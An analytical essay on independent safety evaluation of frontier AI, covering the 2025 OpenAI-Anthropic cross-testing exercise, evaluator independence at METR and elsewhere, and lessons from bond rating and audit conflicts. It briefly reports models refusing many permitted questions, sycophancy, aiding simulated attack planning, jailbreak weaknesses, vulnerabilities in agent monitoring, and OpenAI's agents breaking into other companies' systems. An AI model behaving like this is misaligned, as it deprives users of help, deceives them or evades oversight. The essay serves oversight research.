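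In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They used ordinary APIs but relaxed some filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings before both published on August 27.

Anthropic and OpenAI each criticized and praised the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). But it judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

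OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for hallucination (making things up). The models followed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

The praise is fairly credible, because neither company had an obvious commercial reason to invent it. The criticism needs more care, because Anthropic used Claude to conduct thousands of the test conversations and to score them. The Claude judge usually couldn't see which model it was scoring, but it could still have given higher scores to answers that resembled Claude's own.

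Anthropic had also built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues thought the software was almost certainly the cause. Other tests probably favored the other company's model. For example, OpenAI's testers had developed one set of hostile conversations by attacking particular models, then replayed them to Claude, which may not share those models' weaknesses. Both companies warned readers not to make precise comparisons.

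This was less than full peer review. The companies ran their own tests instead of repeating each other's, and they examined only models that were already public, so the results could not influence the decision to release them. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. However, OpenAI said that Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models matched its own internal findings. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their work because they take so much organizing. They thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more models, which supports Merton's norm of communism as well as his norm of skepticism.

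On August 1, 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API after learning that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to develop competing products. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* says OpenAI had reportedly been comparing Claude with its own models on programming, writing and safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but a developer can use the same comparison both to assess a rival's safety and to improve its own product.

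In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had negotiated a second exercise. It would have covered only models already on sale, and neither company would have kept the other's data, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. A source who knew about the talks was unsure whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) says the companies abandoned the agreement, but it relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting for this claim.

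Ehsan gives several reasons why rivals might refuse. A tester learns where a model fails and what it can do, which a company would normally treat as a trade secret. The tester could also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. These risks seem modest for a model that competitors can already pay to use. They are much greater before a model is released, which is also when a warning would be most valuable.

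Another deterrent is liability. If a company releases a model after a rival's written warning, the warning can become evidence in court. This risk makes companies less likely to volunteer, but it also gives them a reason to heed the warning, because ignoring it could be expensive. Ehsan suggests that requiring every developer to take part would stop those who volunteer from bearing this risk alone.

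Antitrust law may be a smaller obstacle to joint testing than it first appears. InfoCom reports lawyers' warnings that coordination among the leading developers could count as restricting production. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the US government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. The lawyers' objection obviously applies to an agreement to slow development, but an agreement to test models already on sale doesn't directly limit what anyone produces.

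Rivals may also be less skeptical than the scientists Mitroff interviewed. Two companies that test each other's models every few months may be lenient, since each knows that its own model is next. Ehsan worries that two dominant companies could certify each other and keep out smaller competitors without making anyone much safer. That would be harder if more companies took part and published their tests, because someone else could then contradict an overly generous verdict.

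### The objection that evaluation is product testing

A developer might reply that none of these norms apply to it, because Merton was describing an institution whose goal is to extend knowledge, whereas a company tests a model to decide whether to sell it. Nobody expects a carmaker to publish its designs or let outsiders inspect its brakes. *Position* notes that AI was once a way of modeling human thinking, and that many people now see it as a tool that could surpass or replace human thinking.

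The objection is right about a lot of everyday testing. An engineer who routinely tests model snapshots to fix bugs doesn't need to publish the results. The objection is also right that scientific norms can't settle how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

But a system card also contains claims about the world, such as that a model cannot replace a leading biologist. Such a claim is true or false regardless of who employs the person making it, and a commercial purpose does not make it easier to verify. The developer also asks people outside the company to rely on such claims. If the results were only for internal use, the developer could reasonably keep them to itself, but then it couldn't expect them to reassure the public.

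The comparison with cars also supports the other side. People trust brakes partly because engineers have long experience of how brakes fail, drivers soon notice a failure, and regulators and courts can hold the manufacturer responsible. AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure, and a rare disaster might be the first visible sign that a test was wrong. With so little experience behind it, AI testing needs more outside checking than brake testing does.

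Product tests can meet scientific standards. NIST tests face recognition products using the same protocol for every company, and it publishes the errors. This doesn't require changing anyone's motives, because the companies don't run the tests or write the reports.

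## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the developer

NIST can give every face recognition company the same test because it is a government agency with its own budget, staff and images. Most evaluators of frontier AI models, by contrast, need something from the developer, such as an unreleased model, a fee or permission to publish. An evaluator can be independent of the developer in one respect and dependent on it in another, so readers learn little from hearing that an evaluator is independent unless they know in which respects.

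### The parts of independence

Evaluators differ in whether they take money from AI companies. METR has not accepted funding from them. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, the organization gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but some from large AI companies such as Google. Free use of a model is also worth money. METR accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

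An evaluator can get money from someone other than the developer more easily than it can get access, because only the developer has an unreleased model or the records of how it was trained. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

An evaluator also needs to choose its own methods. Otherwise it has to accept the developer's view of what was worth testing.

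An evaluator without the right to publish can do excellent work that helps nobody outside the company. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody formally expected the results to inform a release. METR did not want people to call this an audit. Its terms were much better by early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review confidential evidence. METR says it needed the companies' approval to disclose any of that evidence, but they had no editorial control over its report.

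Legal protection matters for the people who talk to an evaluator as well as for the evaluator. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, even if a contract entitles them to interviews.

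Staff ties between evaluators and developers are difficult to avoid. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier developers to hire the people it needs. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI later has a reason to soften criticism of it now, even if their current employer takes no money from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction.

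The last part is continuity, the ability to keep testing new models. Developers release them every few months, so if an evaluator can test only one, its findings soon go out of date.

### What AEF-1 requires

Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of AEF-1's conditions. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model any question, and ideally should be able to examine the model's internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and revise its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the scope, the methods and how it presents the results. AEF-1 also asks for transparency about methods.

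These conditions cover several of the parts well, but they apply to one evaluation at a time. An evaluation done in March could meet all of them even if the developer had stopped answering the evaluator's emails by September.

A public letter of September 2026 focuses on ownership and money instead. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed it after Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories ask that frontier developers not own, govern or have other significant business with these evaluators, and that no payment depend on what the evaluators find. An evaluator paid a flat fee by the developer could meet these conditions. They may be too lenient, since the volunteers who valued a company for a flat fee were about as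 biased as those with a stake in its price.

Adan and colleagues make a different complaint about AEF-1, which is that the organizations that drafted such standards mostly had the infrastructure to meet them already. METR, for example, contributed staff to the work on AEF-1, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Adan and colleagues compared eight evaluations by African researchers with the standard and found that none documented all of AEF-1's conditions, though they concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

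### Who designs a test and who controls what it runs on

Adan and colleagues call evaluators independent if they can use their own judgment and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. They also require that the evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and that their institution last long enough to keep doing so.

They propose a framework for finding out who meets this definition, called PAAI for power, access, adequacy and independence. Its most useful idea is to divide power into two kinds. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

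An evaluator can control how a test is designed but not how it is run, or the other way around. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed a benchmark called Uhura by translating two English tests into six African languages. It then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through those companies' own services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues call this dependent innovation. They call the reverse, where an institution runs tests that others wrote, execution without design. An evaluator that controls neither is in what they call an extractive collaboration, and one that controls both has constrained independence, because its resources still limit what it can do.

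Three researchers used PAAI and public documents to rate twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. They rated each project separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Only two projects achieved high independence. One was a study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, of how much data speech recognition needs in two African languages. It used about 20 hours of processor time, and a foundation paid for it. The other, SAfriSenti, analyzed the sentiment of tweets in southern African languages, using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Projects that controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved at most partial independence.

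That finding is less informative than it looks because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. As they acknowledge, an evaluator without infrastructure could therefore hardly score well. They also treat a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own, but a technology company's credits as only partly its own. This distinction is reasonable because a company can usually withdraw credits at will, although a foundation can also decline to renew a grant.

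The two successes also have little to do with frontier models. Sunbird trained the speech models it tested, so its study was an in-house evaluation, like those OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own models. SAfriSenti adapted existing models, and neither project had to ask a frontier developer for anything. PAAI is useful for judging whether evaluators can manage without their suppliers, but conflicts of interest have to be checked separately, because a frontier developer that tests its own model has plenty of both kinds of authority.

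The African researchers were not always limited by hardware. A Spanish team tested fetal ultrasound software on scans from five African countries, using a single consumer graphics card. African hospitals supplied the images, and ten of their staff became co-authors, but the design and analysis were done in Spain.

### Three joint tests by government institutes

Adan and colleagues then checked whether the same division appears among richer countries. Between November 2024 and July 2025, an international network of government AI institutes published three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia led none of the exercises but ran its own tests in two. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three, so national income can't fully explain the division.

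Kenya's role grew from annotating and analyzing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks about fraud and phishing in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own guide. The automated scorers' results differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scorer. In most risk categories, the automated scorers did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

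The records don't show that Kenya's lack of control caused the scoring errors, or even that Kenya wanted to run the models. Institutes may have agreed to specialize, and the reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's. Still, the multilingual test used two open-weight models, so no developer could have denied anyone access to them. An evaluator can therefore be fully independent of the developer and still depend on another evaluator for computers, scoring rules and an invitation to the next exercise.

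### Five constructed cases

Suppose five evaluators test the same developer's models. A nonprofit funded by donations tests unreleased models under an agreement that lets the developer remove confidential facts from the report but not change its conclusions. A consultancy is paid a large fee under a three-year contract, and the developer decides whether to publish its report. An academic on a university salary tests the public model with free credits from the developer. A rival developer buys access to the same public model. A publicly funded state institute tests unreleased models under a voluntary agreement.

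The table gives a rough judgment of how much hold the developer has over each of them.

| Developer's hold through | Nonprofit | Consultancy | Academic | Rival developer | State institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Slight | Strong | Slight | None | None |
| Access | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Choice of method | Slight | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Slight |
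| Publication | Moderate | Strong | Slight | Slight | Moderate |
| Legal threats | Slight | Slight | Strong | Strong | Slight |
| Staff ties | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Continuity | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

The nonprofit, which resembles METR, reaches its own conclusions, but the developer can decline to invite it back. The consultancy's access is more secure because it lasts three years, and it may end up knowing more than anyone else outside the company. But the public has the least reason to believe the consultancy, because the developer chooses which of its reports to release. A clause giving the consultancy the right to publish would put it in a much better position, even if the fee stayed the same.

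Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models from the inside, and The Straits Times reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Academics may rely on developers for free credits, a dependence that is easy to overlook because the credits seem like a small gift. Uhura's team had free credits from OpenAI, tested OpenAI's models, and included several co-authors who worked for OpenAI. This doesn't mean its results were wrong. But none of the companies whose credit programs the African projects used discloses its rules on what researchers may publish, and researchers typically have to reapply when the credits run out. Academics who can afford to pay for access should probably do so, although paying customers can also lose their accounts.

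The rival developer does well in the table, yet few people would call it impartial, since it gains customers if the model looks bad. The seven parts measure independence from the developer, and an evaluator can be independent in that sense and still have a conflict of interest. The state institute may have a milder conflict if its government wants AI companies to invest in the country. The institute also needs the developer's cooperation, though not its money. The UK AI Security Institute had no chance to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch.

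Whether an evaluator is independent enough depends on the question. An academic can show that a public chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili without the company's agreement. But finding out whether the company's internal monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent requires an evaluator with access to the company's internal systems.

### The argument that independence is impossible

None of the five is free of the developer in every respect, and some people think no useful evaluator could be. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of structural capture, according to which researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if nobody censors them. A full version of the argument runs like this:

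1. A valid test of a frontier model needs access that only the developer can give.
2. Whoever gives access can withdraw it.
3. Evaluators need access again and again to survive.
4. Evaluators who depend on a developer in this way shift their findings in its favor.

The argument that no useful evaluation is independent has four premises. Each is often true, but each has exceptions, some of them important. If all four always held, the conclusion would be hard to reject.

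Some good tests need nothing from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's early 2025 evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having had no company involvement. DeepSeek had published the models, so anyone with enough computing power could run them. A paying customer can also show that a closed model is able to do something dangerous.

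A paying customer can't show much about what the model would do without its safeguards, or how the company uses it internally. In a comment on draft European rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that tests through an API miss some systemic risks. It welcomes the draft's inclusion of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. Evaluators therefore need access that only the company can grant for many tests that could reassure the public, but not for many that could alarm it, since showing that a danger exists usually takes less access than ruling one out.

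A developer can give up its power to withdraw an evaluator's access to a model, either permanently by publishing the model's weights or for a limited time by contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights before a review starts, so that the developer is less likely to restrict access halfway through or stop evaluators from pursuing a worrying result. A law could go further and require developers to provide access.

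The same paper lists contract terms for revoking access among the possible security measures, and a developer does need some way to shut out an evaluator who leaks secrets. But if the developer alone decides what counts as a security problem, it can also shut out an evaluator who finds something embarrassing. A contract also covers only the current review, and the developer may not sign another.

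**The need for repeated access.** METR doesn't need any one developer to stay in business. It is funded mostly by donations, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has also worked with five developers, so if it lost one it could still work with the others. Academics and state institutes don't depend on any one developer for money either, because they have salaries and budgets.

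But METR's success may not be typical. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for such work unpredictable and insufficient. An evaluator can also stay solvent but lose its main work. If every developer shut METR out, it could still study public models, but it couldn't examine the developers' internal monitoring, and some of its donors might lose interest. The premise is too strong as a claim about whether evaluators can survive, but roughly right about their influence, at least for those who specialize in unreleased models and internal systems.

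**The effect on findings.** METR has provided some of the best evidence that dependence affects evaluators. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses several companies, acknowledges that METR relies on strong working relationships with them and that this influenced the project. METR offered the companies a "silent exit option" and was fairly reluctant to contest the redactions they requested. Some details that supported the main claims were removed from the report without any note, and in some cases METR refrained from making an unflattering claim.

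The silent exit is perhaps the most serious of these concessions. If it let a company leave without publicity, as the name suggests, readers can't tell whether any did. The report could then include only the companies with the least to hide, much as companies published the Chatbot Arena scores they liked.

But the shift in findings can be small. In the experiment with professional auditors, those who imagined that the company had hired them were only somewhat more likely to approve its accounts, and most still objected. METR has criticized companies that gave it access. In March 2026 it reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and in September Anthropic still let it test Claude Opus 5.5 before release. In October METR published similar findings about OpenAI.

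So criticism doesn't automatically end the relationship. But these cases are fairly easy, because a company can fix a vulnerability and thank whoever found it. A harder test would be whether a developer invites METR back after METR publicly says that the developer's finished model is too dangerous to release.

### Never complete and never enough

Evaluators who need deep access will probably never be completely independent, but their work may still be independent enough to be useful.

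Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and every evaluator gives sound models a clean report. Suppose also that flawed models get a clean report 20% of the time from a fully independent evaluator, 40% of the time from one who depends on the developer, and 80% of the time from the developer's own staff. After a clean report, the chance that a model is flawed falls from 50% to about 17% with the independent evaluator, 29% with the dependent one, and 44% with the developer's staff.

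With these invented numbers, the dependent evaluator lets through twice as many flawed models as the independent one, but a reader still learns far more from it than from the developer. People would lose that information if they treated independence as all or nothing. Whether 29% is low enough depends on the flaw. It might be acceptable if the model sometimes gets tax questions wrong, but not if it helps people make pathogens.

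When an evaluator that depends on the developer reports a flaw, readers have good reason to believe it, because the evaluator had a motive to avoid finding it. Dependence mainly makes the evaluator's reassurances less credible. Unfortunately, a developer about to release a model usually wants reassurance, and so do its customers.

### A shared pool of staff, funders and beliefs

Evaluators might not be independent even if they had their own money and a legal right to access models. The people who evaluate frontier models tend to come from the same small community as the people who build them. The two groups may have worked together, share some donors, and agree about which risks matter. An evaluator could therefore approve of a developer without being pressured, because it thinks the way the developer does.

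METR has become the main example of an evaluator whose independence is disputed. According to The Straits Times, critics including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Barnes worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the dangers of AI seriously.

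METR replies that it is funded by donations and takes nothing from AI companies or their executives. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It names many of its donors, discloses a small contract with the European AI Office, and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Its rule on employee donations used to be less strict. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

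The reply addresses direct payment, but Sacks was complaining about ties, which can be indirect. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz answered that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said the shares did not literally go to that organization. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

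Even if Bass is right about the money, the tie is much weaker than a fee. METR would benefit from Anthropic's success only if the shares rose, the foundation gave more away, and some of that reached METR. The allegation also concerns METR's motives and doesn't show that any of its findings were wrong. A better check would be to compare how METR treats Anthropic with how it treats others. It spent about three weeks each on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems and criticized both. Its estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research was also inconvenient for the company. A few reports can't rule out subtler favoritism, but the public record so far shows little sign of it.

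Sacks's two criticisms also imply opposite errors in METR's reports. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. If METR shares Anthropic's beliefs and those beliefs are alarmist, its reports should make models look too dangerous, but if it is protecting Anthropic, they should make Anthropic's models look too safe. Both could be true at once, for instance if METR exaggerated the danger of AI in general and trusted Anthropic too much to handle it. But a critic should say which error to look for, because a frightening report about an Anthropic model would support the charge of alarmism and weaken the charge of protecting Anthropic.

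Shared beliefs do the most harm when they lead several evaluators to miss the same flaws. If two evaluators each miss 30% of serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% of them. If they learned the same methods from the same people, that figure could be as high as 30%, in which case the second evaluator would catch nothing the first had missed. Stricter rules about donations wouldn't reduce this overlap.

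Cooling-off periods might help a little, but the field has only a few hundred specialists, and a long ban on people from frontier developers would exclude many who know how the models work. Bringing in evaluators with other backgrounds seems more promising. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight, and the joint tests illustrate one practical problem with such control. Kenyan researchers were better placed than Singapore's to notice that an automated scorer was misjudging answers in Kiswahili, but Singapore's institute set the scoring rules.

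## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A wider range of evaluators would catch more mistakes, but it would also make it easier for developers who choose their own evaluator to pick a lenient one. Companies have chosen their own credit raters, accountants and pollution auditors for decades, so there is much better evidence about this arrangement from those fields than from AI.

### How a client shops for a lenient examiner

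Suppose a developer has a flawed model and wants a clean report. Three honest evaluators are available, and each has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. If the developer has to accept the first report, its chance of a clean one is 20%. If it can withhold bad reports and try the next evaluator, its chance rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³), and the public sees only the clean report. Companies that tested many variants on Chatbot Arena and published the best score benefited from luck in the same way.

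A developer can pick a lenient evaluator before any testing begins. It can read the evaluators' earlier reports, ask how each would approach the job, and hire the one with the least demanding methods. A rule that developers must publish every report would not stop this, because there would be no bad report to publish.

Evaluations then become more lenient on average, even if no evaluator changes its standards. Suppose a strict firm and a lenient firm start with half the clients each, and every year a fifth of the strict firm's remaining clients switch to the lenient one. After three years the strict firm has about 26% of the market, and its managers have probably noticed that its strictness is driving clients away.

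One party can choose the evaluator and another can pay it. If a regulator chooses the evaluator and the developer only pays, the evaluator loses nothing by being strict. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator can still look for a lenient one, even if a charity pays.

### Bond ratings when the seller pays

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an employee at one agency doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor, according to Keller Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. An agency that refused to give the top grade would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival. This happened even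 though the government had certified the agencies.

The crisis can't show how much the fees mattered, though, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake.

A change in who paid for bond ratings provides cleaner evidence. Standard and Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already switched. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from before and after 1974. While Standard and Poor's charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched, they rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The increase appeared only on bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, where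 the temptation to please the issuer was greater.

Moody's charged issuers throughout, so economic changes that affected both agencies should cancel out in the comparison. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, and Standard and Poor's might have been too harsh before 1974. But if it had only been correcting that, it would have had little reason to raise ratings only where the fees were large.

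Issuers still generally choose and pay the credit rating agencies that rate their securities, and governments have found this arrangement hard to replace. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

### Arthur Andersen and the rules after Enron

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for consulting and other work. An honest audit could therefore have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. The two fees together were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could have managed without Enron. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, which did the audit.

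The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made the partners in charge of an audit hand it over after five years. It moved the hiring of the auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors' work.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor under these rules, although different people within the company make the choice. Auditors' concern for their reputation is supposed to keep them honest. Scholl acknowledges that Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron, but says governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000.

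### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat went further by testing a new system for pollution audits. Many factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 of these factories for two years. They randomly assigned half to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

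Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

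Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's false reports weren't simply due to incompetence. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Presumably they expected the regulator to act now that it was getting more accurate reports.

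This is the best available evidence that changing who chooses and pays an examiner can make reports more honest. But Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements together for every factory in the new system, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Perhaps the repeat measurements accounted for most of the improvement, because an auditor who expects an engineer to check a chimney has a good reason to measure it properly. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, which gives a hint about its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn how the checks worked.

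The Gujarat results therefore don't show that a central pool would work without repeat checks. Those checks would also be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can put a second probe into the same chimney, and an evaluator can rerun a multiple-choice test, but nobody has a simple way to confirm that a model would never sabotage its developer's work.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Developers still choose their own evaluators. In the fall of 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House that committed them to using independent external auditors. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary.

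There is little direct evidence so far that being chosen and paid by the companies they evaluate makes AI evaluators more lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The evaluators she describes fear losing access as well as contracts. Her account is second-hand, but it fits METR's admission that its relationships with companies influenced its risk report.

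Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is the largest example of direct payment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest $1 billion in building capacity over five years, so that figure isn't the price of a contract.

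Accenture and Anthropic already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Anthropic's model Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture also agreed to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers. TechInformed quotes Anthropic as calling this its largest deployment ever. Fudzilla reports that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers.

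Anthropic pays Accenture to look for faults in Claude, but Accenture also buys Claude and earns fees by helping its clients use it. If Accenture's evaluators found something alarming, its consultants would have to explain it to those clients. Accenture would have this problem even if Anthropic paid it nothing for the evaluation.

The agreement probably meets two of the three conditions in the open letter that AI researchers published on the same day. Anthropic doesn't own or govern Accenture, and a bonus for favorable findings would be very hard to defend in public, though only the contract could rule one out. It seems to fail the third, which is that the evaluator has no other significant business with the developer. Tom's Guide pointed out the conflict created by the companies' joint business group, and a partnership of that size is hard to consider insignificant. US rules for financial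 auditors also generally forbid joint ventures with a client.

Accenture's size is the best argument that it can evaluate Anthropic independently. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before Anthropic's, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But Enron was a small client for Andersen as a whole, and Andersen's audits of it still failed. The staff who evaluate Anthropic may depend on it far more than Accenture as a whole does.

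Anthropic does not defend direct payment as a permanent arrangement. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces the company's preference for pooled or government money to a policy framework it published in June 2026. Anthropic says no settled funding system exists yet and the work is urgent. Paying directly in the meantime is reasonable, since waiting for a law could mean years without any evaluators inside the company. Still, preferring pooled or government money costs Anthropic nothing until somebody sets up a fund and asks it to pay.

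The agreement is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to work with several evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team employee-like access and is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

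Using several evaluators could help a great deal, provided all of them can publish. The open letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, recommends giving multiple groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. In the three-evaluator example, a developer that could hide bad reports had a 49% chance of getting a flawed model through. If it had to use all three and publish every report, the chance that none would report the flaw would be 0.8% (0.2³). Shared blind spots would raise that figure, but never above 20%.

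### Donations and public money

METR has shown that an evaluator can raise large sums from donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced that donors had raised about $38 million for a joint project with the research organization RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In six months of 2026, METR raised $71 million in commitments, more than four times its share of the earlier funding. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so some of the money is public.

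Money may no longer be METR's main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Doubling its donations might therefore produce far fewer than twice as many evaluations.

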